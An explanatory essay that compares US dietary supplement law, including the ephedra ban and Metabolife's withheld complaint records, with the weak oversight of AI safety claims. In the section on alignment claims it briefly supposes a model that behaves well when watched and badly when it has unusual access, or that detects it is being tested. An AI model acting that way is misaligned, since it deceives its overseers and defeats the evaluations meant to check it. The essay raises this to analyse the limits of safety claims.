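# Unverified safety claims in AI marketing and lessons from supplement regulation

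## How supplements and AI products reach buyers in the United States

In the United States, a company can usually sell a dietary supplement or a chatbot, and call it safe, without first showing its evidence to any government agency. Dietary supplements are vitamins, minerals, herbs, powders and similar products that people swallow to add to their diet. Since 1994, a federal statute has limited government oversight of them mostly to the period after they go on sale. AI products are in a similar position because Congress has never passed a law requiring anyone to approve a general-purpose AI model before the public can use it.

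Lawyers distinguish premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before it can be sold, from postmarket oversight, which includes monitoring, warnings, recalls and lawsuits once people are using it. New prescription drugs go through both. Supplements mostly get postmarket oversight, and more than thirty years of it have produced a long record of injuries, bans and court cases, whereas mass-market chatbots date only from late 2022. Buyers of supplements and chatbots rely on the seller's word to a similar degree, although the products differ in important ways. A capsule has a fixed recipe, while a chatbot's output depends on what the user types.

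### What the 1994 law did

Congress' *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (DSHEA) regulates supplements mainly by classifying them as food. It defines a supplement as a product meant to supplement the diet that contains a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar ingredient and is labeled "dietary supplement". Under the Act, such a product "shall be deemed to be a food". The maker of a new drug must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for food, medicines and medical devices, that the drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a food maker needs no such permission.

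Substances added to food generally need FDA approval, and before 1994 the agency had tried to stop some supplements by classifying their ingredients as food additives. Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument in 1993, in cases about black currant oil capsules. Congress then settled the matter in DSHEA, which excluded dietary ingredients from the definition of "food additive."

The FDA has no authority to approve supplements before sale. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, a firm generally does not have to give the agency its safety evidence afterwards either. The main exception is that a firm must notify the agency 75 days before selling a supplement that contains certain ingredients new to the market since October 1994. Companies can start selling many other products "without even notifying FDA" (FDA, 2022). Because the agency often does not know when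 a new supplement appears, it cannot keep a complete list of those on sale in the country. It also does not test supplements before sale. Its laboratory resources go first to emergencies and to products that may already have hurt someone.

To force a harmful supplement off the market, the government has to show that the product is "adulterated", the legal term for food unfit to sell. The broadest ground is that the supplement presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people take it as the label directs, or in the ordinary way if the label gives no directions. The government must prove every element of its case, and Congress told courts to decide the question without deferring to the agency. Before the agency refers a case to federal prosecutors for a civil suit, it must give the firm notice and a chance to respond. In an emergency, the health secretary can declare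 a product an imminent hazard, but must then promptly begin a formal proceeding to confirm or withdraw the declaration.

This arrangement gives sellers an incentive not to study their products closely. Without such studies, a company's files contain little that the government can use, so the agency must build its case from injury reports and other people's research.

The supplement industry is regulated. Manufacturers must register their facilities, follow federal rules on clean and consistent production, list ingredients, and pass on any reports of serious harm they receive. They are legally responsible for the safety of their products, but in most cases they do not have to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

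DSHEA's other half concerns claims. A supplement label may carry a structure/function claim, a statement that the product affects the body's normal working. "Calcium builds strong bones" is the standard example. The firm must meet three conditions:

- It must hold substantiation, meaning evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading.
- It must notify the FDA of the claim no later than 30 days after the product first goes on sale with it.
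- It must print a disclaimer in bold type, which begins "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and goes on to deny that the product is meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

The timing in the middle condition is easy to miss. The notice may arrive when the bottle has been in shops for a month, and the evidence stays in the company's files unless someone asks for it. A firm that goes further and promises to treat or prevent a disease has, in law, started selling a drug, and needs approval for one. The whole regulatory path can therefore turn on wording. "Supports memory" can go on a supplement label, and "treats Alzheimer's disease" cannot. (The FDA does review one kind of supplement claim in advance, the "health claim" that links an ingredient to a lower risk of a disease.)

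The disclaimer is the only place on the package where a buyer learns that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. FDA regulations require it on every label panel that carries such a claim, but in December 2025 FDA (2025) told the industry that it was considering dropping that placement rule and would exercise enforcement discretion in the meantime. The change would make only a limited difference to buyers, because the statute would still require the disclaimer itself. In addition, the FDA official Kyle Diamantas conceded in the agency's letter that it had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement", as quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025). In May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's leading trade association, was still pressing for a final rule, according to its announcement *CRN Files Citizen Petition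 Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement* (2026).

### Why Congress wanted it that way

Congress passed DSHEA easily. The Senate approved it by voice vote in August 1994, and the House approved it without objection in October.

The 1994 supplement law grew out of several years of anxiety among people who took vitamins. A 1990 law on nutrition labelling had tightened the rules for health claims on food, and in June 1993 the FDA announced that it was considering new rules for supplements. Sellers told their customers that the agency meant to take the products away. In one television advertisement, armed agents raided the home of the actor Mel Gibson over his vitamin C. Senators Orrin Hatch of Utah and Tom Harkin of Iowa led the bill, and Hatch had substantial financial support from supplement companies. But the concern reached well beyond the industry's supporters. Senator Edward Kennedy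 objected to several provisions, but he also spoke in the Senate debate of the many citizens who use supplements and "who deserve to have them available" (Congressional Record, 1994). In *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, President Clinton (1994) credited "an unofficial army of nutritionally conscious people" with changing the law.

The Act's findings set out its supporters' case. Congress stated that almost half of 260 million Americans regularly took supplements, and that good nutrition might prevent chronic disease and save on health care, which was about to cost the country more than $1 trillion a year. It called safety problems "relatively rare". It said the government should act swiftly against unsafe products but not impose "unreasonable regulatory barriers" that slow the flow of safe products and accurate information. The Congressional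 Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* describes the Act as an attempt to balance these interests.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement trade association, argues that under drug-style regulation there would probably be no supplement industry, and that any surviving products would cost as much as drugs. This seems plausible for ordinary vitamins. Nobody can patent vitamin C, so no company could expect to recoup the cost of large clinical trials, and buyers would learn little they need to know from the trials. The argument is much weaker for new stimulants and concentrated plant extracts, which have no long history of safe use, but DSHEA regulates them under nearly the same rules as vitamins.

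Congress's finding that harm was rare also deserves some suspicion. Supplement makers had no legal duty at the time to report injuries to the government, so nobody could count them well. David Kessler, who ran the FDA when the bill passed, later complained that the public did not understand how dangerous some supplements could be.

### Labels, advertisements and the meaning of deception

The FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency, both regulate what supplement sellers say. The FDA generally handles safety, quality and labelling, and the FTC generally handles advertising. But the FDA also considers advertisements when deciding whether a company is really selling its supplement as a drug. Either agency can act against a firm that breaks the rules it enforces.

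The FTC is the more important of the two agencies for AI because its power does not depend on the kind of product. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy, and it applies to companies that sell chatbots as well as those that sell fish oil. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The commission does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead, or that a particular buyer was misled. An advertiser also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. A long court case over the memory supplement Prevagen dealt with how much evidence is enough.

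A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. No false statement is required, so a company that said nothing about safety could still commit an unfair practice by selling something that hurts people in ways they could not reasonably avoid.

Puffery is praise too vague to test, such as "the best coffee in town", and the law does not treat it as a factual claim. Much of the language used about AI safety is close to the line between the two. "Built with care" is puffery, while "blocks 99% of harmful requests" is a factual claim. The word "safe" could be either, depending on context, and a company accused of deception has a motive to argue that it meant the word as puffery.

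### How an AI model reaches the public

A developer trains a model, tests it, and decides whether the results are good enough. Leading developers then usually publish a system card, their own report on the model's tests and risks, and release the model through an app, through a paid connection that other companies can build on, or as files that anyone can download. Many AI products come from those other companies. A school that buys a tutoring app may be relying on safety claims from a firm that did not train the underlying model and has never seen the full test results.

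Some medical uses are an exception. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and the FDA reviews many such devices before sale. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. As with supplements, the rules that apply depend largely on how the seller describes the product's intended use. A company needs the FDA's permission to offer a program that detects eye disease, but usually not to offer a general assistant, even if people ask it about their eyes.

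No federal agency has a general mandate to approve AI models, but as of December 2026 this needs a large qualification for models at the very top of the market.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable new models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this review as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the signed text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Like DSHEA, the order reflects a wariness of heavy regulation. In the opening lines of the White House's *Promoting Advanced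 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Practice then moved away from the text. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave what the news site Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress reviewed these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concluded that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank opposes the administration, so its conclusion deserves some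 discount, but others describe much the same thing. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had described a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a pending Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Contributors to the legal site Just Security argue that the administration could impose a mandatory permit system only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order does not invoke an existing statute for this purpose.

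The arrangement probably is "de facto licensing" for a handful of models, but it does little to help someone judge a safety claim. The order singles out models by their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, and is not aimed at whether a chatbot is good for a fourteen-year-old or whether an advertisement is accurate. The government also had not released the review framework by September, after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the range of models it covers among the unknowns. Supplement buyers at least get a printed notice that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but federal law requires no equivalent on AI products.

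The administration also relies on promises from AI companies. In late September, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31. Outside audits could be a real improvement on the labs' descriptions of themselves, but so far there is only a deadline for hiring the auditors.

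### Three kinds of safety claim

AI sellers use "safe" and its relatives to mean quite different things, and each meaning calls for its own sort of evidence.

Some claims are about measured performance. Evolv Technologies sold AI-assisted scanners to schools and stadiums, claiming that they detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC challenged this claim as deceptive in 2024. Claims like this are the easiest to test in principle, because a tester can carry a known set of weapons through the scanner and count how many it misses.

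Other safety claims are about a particular group of people, as when a company presents a product as safe for teenagers. NGL Labs marketed its anonymous messaging app to young users and promised that AI moderation would filter out bullying. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney sued the company in 2024. Evidence for such a claim has to come from the group itself, over a realistic period of use, because a product that is harmless to most adults can be bad for a lonely child who uses it for hours every night.

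The most ambitious claims concern a model's dispositions or the risk it poses. Developers call a model "aligned" when it reliably pursues what they and its users intend, even when unobserved. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as its "most aligned frontier model yet". In November 2026 it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, Help Net Security reported that month. These claims are about what a model would do in situations that may not have arisen yet. They are also the easiest to defend as puffery, since "most aligned" has no agreed unit of measurement, although a rating based on published tests is much harder to dismiss that way.

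Buyers cannot check any of these by using the product. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described "credence" qualities, which a customer cannot readily judge even after the purchase. Supplements have many such qualities. Someone who takes a memory pill for a year cannot know how good their memory would have been without it.

A school that uses a weapons scanner sees the alarms but not the knives that pass through undetected, so it learns almost nothing about the miss rate from daily use. Deliberate testing would help, but to be about 95% confident that the scanner misses fewer than one weapon in a hundred, a tester would have to carry about 300 weapons through it and have every one detected.

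Safety claims about teenagers are hard to check against families' experience because serious harm may be rare and still matter enormously. If a chatbot had five million teenage users and seriously harmed one in ten thousand, it would harm five hundred of them, but nearly every family would truthfully report that it had been fine. Parents also seldom read the conversations.

Alignment claims are even harder for buyers to check, because they cover how a model behaves when nobody is watching. A buyer would get a thousand helpful answers from an aligned model, but also from one that behaves well in ordinary use and badly when it has unusual access or a reason to hide something. Even the developer's own tests can give misleading results if the model detects that it is probably being tested. The developer can also replace the model without changing the product's name, so what a customer has learned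 from months of use can go out of date without notice.

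## Ephedra: eleven years from the first reports to a ban

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a Chinese herb that contains ephedrine and related stimulants, known together as ephedrine alkaloids. Like adrenaline, they raise heart rate and blood pressure. Chinese physicians traditionally used the herb for asthma and hay fever. In the 1990s American companies sold it, often with caffeine, to people who wanted to lose weight or have more energy. The industry estimated consumption at up to 2 billion doses a year, according to *Dietary Supplements* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

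Ephedra was the first supplement the FDA banned by regulation under DSHEA, so it is a good test of how well the agency can use its power to remove a popular product already on the market. The FDA's count of ephedra complaints starts in February 1993, and the ban took effect in April 2004.

### The first reports and the 1997 proposal

Users, relatives, doctors and state health agencies voluntarily sent in the early reports. Some described young adults who suffered strokes and other serious harm, which are rare at that age. In 1994 the FDA issued a medical bulletin about possible reactions, and in February 1995 it warned the public about one product that combined ephedra with caffeine. A working group of doctors, pharmacologists and industry representatives met that October and could not agree on what to do. In August 1996 more than half the members of the FDA's Food Advisory Committee concluded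 that nobody could identify a safe level, and recommended taking the products off the market. Most of the others thought a fairly low dose would be reasonably safe.

The agency chose the milder course. In June 1997, after receiving more than 800 reports, it proposed to treat a supplement as adulterated if a serving contained 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine alkaloids, or if the label's directions led to a daily intake of 24 milligrams or more. It also proposed to prohibit combining ephedrine alkaloids with other stimulants and to require a warning against use for more than seven days.

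Sellers could point out that the FDA considered over-the-counter asthma medicines safe, even though they contained 12.5 to 25 milligrams of the same kind of stimulant per dose, up to 150 milligrams a day. But those medicines were for short-term relief of asthma, while dieters were taking ephedra for months. The medicines' labels also told people with heart disease or high blood pressure to ask a doctor first.

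### What thirteen reports could support

Industry groups and the Small Business Administration's advocacy office criticized the proposal, and the House Committee on Science asked GAO to examine it. GAO found that the FDA had based its 8-milligram limit on only 13 of its reports. Obesity trials had shown side effects at 20 milligrams per dose but had not covered lower doses, so the FDA tested products linked to 34 reports. In 13 of those cases, the test was usable and the product contained less than 20 milligrams.

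Several of the 13 were poor evidence. In three, a physician said that the supplement was not the cause. Three people had suffered similar problems before they took the product or well after they stopped. In one case, the FDA tested a sample bought two years after the event, and the maker might have changed the recipe by then. The wider collection was not much better. In a random sample of 92 reports, GAO found that 39% did not state how much the person had taken and 62% had no medical records. The seven-day limit had a different weakness, because the studies behind it concerned use over months or years.

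GAO's criticism was fair. Even if ephedra was dangerous, 13 patchy reports were not enough to tell a safe dose from an unsafe one. GAO did not call the products safe, and it said the number and type of reports justified considering action. It recommended that the FDA gather better evidence before finishing the rule.

In April 2000 the agency withdrew the dose and duration limits. Days earlier it had concluded that ephedra supplements posed a "significant public health hazard", as GAO's Marcia Crosse later told a House subcommittee. The products stayed on sale for four more years.

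The burden of proof explains part of that delay. Crosse (2003), in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*, noted that in September 2001 the FDA stopped the sale of over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with another stimulant or a painkiller. Supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine remained legal. The chemistry was nearly the same, but the FDA bore a burden of proof for supplements that it did not bear for drugs.

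The law was not the only reason for the delay. The health secretary could have declared ephedra an imminent hazard, though no secretary had ever done so for a supplement. The FDA could also have published an advisory letter calling ephedra adulterated, as it did for the herb comfrey. In November 1997, an independent commission that Congress had set up under DSHEA urged the FDA to act swiftly on products like ephedra. After GAO's report, the agency probably feared losing in court, but it had already been collecting complaints for four years when it made its first proposal.

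### The complaints Metabolife kept

Better reports existed, or could have existed. Metabolife International began selling an ephedra and caffeine pill, Metabolife 356, in 1995, and by 1999 its yearly revenue exceeded $1 billion. In April 1998 its president, Michael Ellis, wrote to the FDA that no consumer had ever notified the company of a serious health event caused by the pill. The following February its lawyer went further, telling the agency that consumers had never made Metabolife aware of "any adverse health events".

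In fact, nurses on the company's telephone line took such complaints. Democratic staff in Congress reviewed the records for the House Committee on Government Reform's *Adverse Event Reports from Metabolife* (2002). They found at least 138 reports of significant heart, neurological or psychiatric problems dated before the lawyer's letter, including 12 of heart attack, stroke, seizure or psychosis. In August 1999, shortly after GAO had criticised the FDA's data, Ellis wrote to the agency's commissioner asking for "a better system for reporting suspected adverse health events", according to The Tan Sheet's *Metabolife*.

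The file came out in August 2002, after the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether the company had lied. Lester Crawford, the FDA's deputy commissioner, said the agency had been seeking such reports from the industry since 1997 and that Metabolife had resisted "every step of the way", according to Natural Products Insider's *FDA, Metabolife at Odds Over Ephedra AERs*. Ellis later pleaded guilty to making false statements to federal regulators. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $20,000, according to The Tan Sheet's *Metabolife Federal Probe Spurs Release Of Ephedrine Complaint Records*.

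His crime was making a false statement. If he had kept quiet about the complaints, he would have broken no reporting rule, because supplement makers had no duty to pass them on until Congress required it in 2006. Drug companies already had to report serious, unexpected events within 15 days.

GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (2003) counted 14,684 call records with at least one adverse event, including 18 reports of heart attack, 26 of stroke, 43 of seizure and 5 of death. But fewer than half the records gave the caller's age or any medical history, and sometimes the only evidence of an event was a single word, such as "stroke". The congressional staff found signs that Metabolife had asked for or obtained medical records in only 29 of 1,985 significant cases.

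Three consultants paid by Metabolife concluded that the file showed no danger. They had a limited point, since GAO also said it could not establish cause from these records. But Metabolife rarely asked for medical records, so it was unlikely to find proof that its product had hurt anyone. The secrecy probably did the most harm by delaying an investigation. In 1998 the FDA could have phoned the callers, collected hospital records and tested leftover pills, but by 2002 it had to work from redacted notes, many of them years old.

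### Steve Bechler and the RAND review

On February 17, 2003, Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after collapsing at spring training in Florida. He had been taking an ephedra supplement, and the county medical examiner concluded that it had contributed to his death. Bechler was also overweight, had high blood pressure and was exercising in heat he was not used to. Ephedra's role was about as ambiguous as in many of the reports the FDA already had, but his death drew far more attention. Eleven days later the FDA announced a proposed warning label, and in early March it asked for public comment on whether ephedra supplements were adulterated.

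The agency also had new evidence in a review the health department had commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. Shekelle, Hardy and colleagues published the results in a medical journal in March 2003 as *Efficacy and Safety of Ephedra and Ephedrine for Weight Loss*. They searched nine databases and found 52 controlled trials of ephedra or ephedrine for weight loss or athletic performance.

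To measure the benefit, the reviewers pooled 20 weight-loss trials that lasted at least eight weeks. People who took ephedra with caffeine-containing herbs lost about 1 kilogram a month more than people on placebo. No trial followed participants for more than six months, and the reviewers found no trials of herbal ephedra for athletic performance.

Fifty trials with a placebo group had usable data on side effects. The table gives the main results. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a symptom were twice as high with the stimulant as with placebo, and a confidence interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

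| Symptoms | Trials | With ephedra or ephedrine | With placebo | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric, such as anxiety or agitation | 8 | 59 of 351 | 16 of 273 | 3.64 (1.91 to 7.31) |
| Tremor, insomnia, sweating | 13 | 138 of 587 | 39 of 365 | 3.37 (2.19 to 5.31) |
| Heart palpitations | 11 | 51 of 563 | 18 of 386 | 2.29 (1.27 to 4.32) |
| Nausea, vomiting and similar | 10 | 88 of 568 | 46 of 432 | 2.15 (1.39 to 3.38) |
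| High blood pressure | 5 | 7 of 305 | 3 of 257 | 2.19 (0.49 to 13.34) |

Most of the trials also used caffeine, so Shekelle and colleagues could not say how much of the effect came from ephedra. This uncertainty hardly mattered to buyers, since most ephedra products contained caffeine too.

Nobody in the trials had a heart attack, a stroke or any other serious event, but the trials treated only 1,706 people, too few to rule out rare harms. If ephedra seriously harmed one user in a thousand, there was roughly an 80% chance of at least one case in the trials. If it harmed one in ten thousand, there would most likely have been no cases in the trials, but a hundred among a million users. Many of the weight-loss trials had also screened out people with heart disease.

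The reviewers had to rely on case reports for rare harms. They screened more than 18,000, most of them from Metabolife, and examined 284 in detail. They called a case a "sentinel event" if records confirmed the harm, the person had taken the stimulant within the previous 24 hours or had traces of it in blood or urine, and doctors had investigated and excluded other causes. They found 22 sentinel events involving ephedra: two deaths, three heart attacks, nine strokes, three seizures and five psychiatric cases. About half of all the sentinel events, including those with ephedrine, involved people aged 30 or younger.

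Even these cases could not prove that ephedra kills. Some young people have strokes without taking anything, and nobody knew how many young people used ephedra, so nobody could calculate whether users had more strokes than other young people. Counting reports was even less useful because a study for the FDA had estimated that the agency heard of fewer than 1% of adverse events linked to supplements. A doctor can check whether a pill is causing a symptom like a racing heart by seeing whether it stops when the patient quits the pill and returns when the patient starts again, but that check is impossible after a death. Shekelle and colleagues concluded only that the cases raised the possibility of a causal link.

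### Was it safe when people followed the label?

Metabolife's main defence was that no evidence tied ephedra to serious harm when people used it responsibly, at the recommended dose and without any of the medical conditions listed on the label. The label allowed up to eight caplets a day for up to 12 weeks.

The company's file weakens the claim about dose. Crosse testified that, among the records of heart attack, stroke, seizure or death that gave the amount taken, 97% listed an amount within the label's limit. Only 40% of the records of these serious events gave an amount, and callers may have understated it, but little in the file suggests that overdoses were the main problem. The industry has a slightly better case on duration, although most of the serious records that gave this information described use within the label's limit. In 29% of them, the person had used the pill for longer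 than the label allowed, compared with 9% of all records that gave a duration.

The condition about existing illness weakens the defence most. FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) noted that about one adult in four had high blood pressure, and that 31% of those people did not know it. Early heart disease can also go unnoticed for years. A warning to people with high blood pressure cannot protect those who have never been diagnosed. Overweight people, the likely customers for a diet pill, are also more likely than others to have these conditions.

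Sellers also cited the herb's thousands of years of use in Asian medicine. The FDA replied that it knew of no systematic record of side effects among patients who took it, and that practitioners had mainly used ephedra for breathing problems. Its traditional use is therefore very little evidence that healthy people can safely take it with caffeine to lose weight.

### How the FDA finally made its case

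The FDA's argument for the 2004 rule began with pharmacology. Drugs that act like adrenaline raise blood pressure, and sustained higher blood pressure causes more strokes and heart attacks. The complaints were consistent with what doctors would expect from such a drug. The FDA no longer tried to derive a dose from the complaints, as it had in its 1997 proposal, and it conceded that isolated reports might not be enough to establish a risk.

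The most useful evidence came from a trial that the industry liked to cite. Boozer and colleagues gave 167 carefully screened overweight people either ephedra with kola nut, a source of caffeine, or a placebo for six months. The ephedra group lost about 12 pounds and the placebo group about 6. Blood pressure readings at the clinic showed no difference between the groups. But participants also wore monitors that measured their blood pressure throughout the day, and after four weeks the ephedra group's average was about 4 points higher. Caffeine's effect on blood pressure fades within two weeks, so the FDA attributed the difference to ephedra. Medicines that lower blood pressure by 4 to 6 points significantly reduce strokes and heart attacks, and the FDA inferred that a similar rise would increase them.

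This is an inference from the benefits of lowering blood pressure to the harm of raising it. Nobody had directly counted the extra strokes, but the inference is strong because the link between blood pressure and stroke is well established, even within the normal range.

The FDA read DSHEA's "significant or unreasonable risk" standard as requiring evidence of risk, but not proof that the product had injured particular people. It treated a risk as unreasonable if the risk outweighed the product's benefits when people followed the label's directions. By that test, even a fairly small risk of stroke can be unreasonable if the product has little benefit. The FDA considered modest, short-term weight loss too small a benefit to justify ephedra's risks, and found no good evidence that ephedra supplements improved athletic performance.

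This test puts supplement makers in an awkward position. If ephedra had treated obesity effectively, that would have weighed heavily in its favour, but a company that sold it for that purpose would have been selling an unapproved drug.

### The court challenge

Nutraceutical Corporation, a Utah company that sold a low-dose product, sued, and in April 2005 Judge Tena Campbell ruled in its favour. She held that Congress had not meant the FDA to weigh benefits, because that would in effect make sellers prove their products useful. She also held that the agency had not shown an unreasonable risk at 10 milligrams a day or less.

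The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed her ruling in August 2006 in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach*. The judges reasoned that "unreasonable" must mean something different from "significant", or Congress would not have used both words. A significant risk is a great danger, while the reasonableness of a risk depends on what a person gains by taking it. The judges also said the burden of proof had not moved to the seller, because the FDA had gathered the evidence and weighed the risks against the benefits at its own expense.

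The court also held that DSHEA's instruction that judges decide such questions without deferring to the agency applies only to cases the government brings against a company. When a company challenges a regulation, judges apply the usual, more deferential standard. The FDA can therefore defend a regulation more easily than it can win a lawsuit, but writing one takes a great deal of work, and the record for the ephedra rule exceeded 130,000 pages.

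The FDA's case was weakest on low doses. Shekelle and colleagues had found no ephedra trial that used less than 32 milligrams a day. The agency relied partly on a pharmacologist, Mario Inchiosa, who had estimated the effects of small doses from a study of people given adrenaline by infusion. Nutraceutical objected that such a study is a poor guide to the effects of a swallowed pill. The Tenth Circuit left the scientific judgement to the FDA, noting that Inchiosa had allowed for the difference in potency and that the 1996 advisory committee had not found a safe level either. The result seems reasonable given how little benefit the product offered, but it let the agency ban a dose that no trial of the herb had tested.

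SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling* quotes the company's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, warning that the FDA could now tell any seller "you're out of here". That fear looks exaggerated, because rulemaking for this single ingredient took seven years. The appeal ended in May 2007, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach* (2007).

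### Poisonings after the ban

Reports of ephedra poisoning at American poison centres fell by about 98%, from 10,326 in 2002, the peak year, to 180 in 2013, according to Zell-Kanter and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. Crosse had given a much lower figure for 2002, 1,428 adverse events, so the two counts evidently used different definitions. Still, a fall this large within one series is hard to explain without people using less ephedra.

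The federal ban explains much of the fall in ephedra poisonings, though probably not all of it. Illinois banned ephedra products in 2003, and General Nutrition Centers, the largest specialty chain, and three other major retailers stopped selling them that year. Some manufacturers were already offering "ephedra-free" versions. A number of these contained bitter orange, whose stimulant, synephrine, is chemically similar to ephedrine. Any harm from these versions would not appear in a count of ephedra poisonings.

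## Reports of harm from supplements

After the ephedra ban, a supplement company could still legally keep customers' complaints to itself, as Metabolife had. Congress passed the *Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act* in December 2006, and its reporting requirement took effect a year later.

### What the 2006 law requires

When the company named on a supplement's label receives a report of a serious adverse event in the United States, it must send the report to the FDA within 15 business days, with a copy of the label. This applies whether the company makes, packs or distributes the product. An event is serious if it results in death, a life-threatening experience, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the person needs medical treatment to prevent one of these. The company must also forward any medical details about the event that it receives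 in the following year. The label must carry a US address or telephone number so that people can report problems.

The company does not have to decide whether its product was to blame, and sending a report does not count as an admission. But the deadline starts only when the company receives a complaint, so it has nothing to report if no one complains, and doctors and customers are not required to tell anyone. The company must keep records of milder complaints for six years and show them to inspectors, but it does not have to submit them. In 2009, GAO recommended that the FDA seek the power to collect reports of these milder complaints too.

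FDA's advice to the public describes serious reactions more loosely than the reporting rules for companies do. *How to Report a Problem with Dietary Supplements* (2025) lists itching, fatigue and loss of appetite among reactions that may be serious, and invites people to report them online. A company that received a complaint of itching would usually have no duty to report it to FDA.

For years the FDA kept these reports in a database that it now calls the Human Foods Complaint System. According to the FDA's *Human Foods Complaint System (HFCS)*, the database combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones from consumers and health workers, and includes complaints about bad taste or broken packaging. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), would replace it in May. The FDA now lists food among the products AEMS covers,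 along with drugs, vaccines, medical devices and tobacco, so supplement reports should be there by now.

### How much harm goes unreported

The most quoted estimate is that the FDA receives reports of fewer than 1% of the adverse events linked to supplements. It comes from a paper that A. Walker wrote for the FDA in March 2000, but people often credit it to *Adverse Event Reporting For Dietary Supplements* (2001), a review that repeated it. The review was by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog. The office itself examined the FDA's files. The agency had received 2,547 reports from 1994 through 1999, about 425 a year, when more than 100 million people were taking supplements. According to the FDA, fewer than ten reports had come directly from manufacturers.

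Any such percentage depends heavily on what counts as an adverse event. The watchdog also cited a survey in which 12% of herbal product users, or 11.9 million people, said they had had side effects. The 2,547 reports equal about 0.02% of that number. But many of those people probably had nothing worse than a headache or an upset stomach, and the FDA can do its job without hearing about most of them. The 1% estimate does not measure the share of serious injuries the agency misses.

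The supplement industry disputes the figure for other reasons. According to Nutraceuticals World's *CRN Challenges Widely Cited AER Statistics* (2012), the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, complained that the figure was out of date because it came before the 2006 Act. The council also argued that the FDA might receive few reports because supplements are among the safest products it regulates, not because manufacturers are hiding anything. The first objection is right. The second is plausible for ordinary vitamins, but a low number of reports could also mean that manufacturers aren't reporting harm.

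The law produced more reports. In 2013 GAO counted 6,307 from 2008 through 2011, and 71% of them were reports of serious adverse events that companies had to submit. These mandatory reports rose from 689 in 2008 to 2,040 in 2011. Voluntary reports averaged about 460 a year, close to the level of the 1990s. Supplements probably did not become three times as dangerous in three years. FDA officials attributed the rise to stricter enforcement and to lawsuits, including several over the diet pill Hydroxycut, that made companies more wary of withholding reports.

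From fiscal 2008 through 2012, inspectors found 17 cases in which a supplement firm had not submitted a required report of harm, and three in which the report was late. The true number is surely higher, since the FDA inspected only 120 supplement firms in 2008 and 410 in the first nine months of 2012, which was still perhaps a fifth of those on its list. HBW Insight's *Supplement Adverse Event Reports Grow, But FDA Says 'Serious' Intel Is Short* quotes an FDA official describing companies that called with "400 or 500 case reports" they wanted to submit. Other firms were hard to reach. When the inspector general bought 127 weight-loss and immune-support products for a 2012 study, a fifth of them lacked the required contact details, though the sample was not meant to represent the whole industry.

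Poison centres, which give free medical advice by telephone, offer one outside check on the FDA's count. Michael F. Mangano, the second-ranking official in the inspector general's office, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that the centres had received an estimated 13,000 reports about supplements in 1999, when the FDA received 460 (*Testimony of Michael F. Mangano*). However, the centres' figure could include cases in which no one was harmed, such as a toddler who swallowed a parent's vitamins and stayed well.

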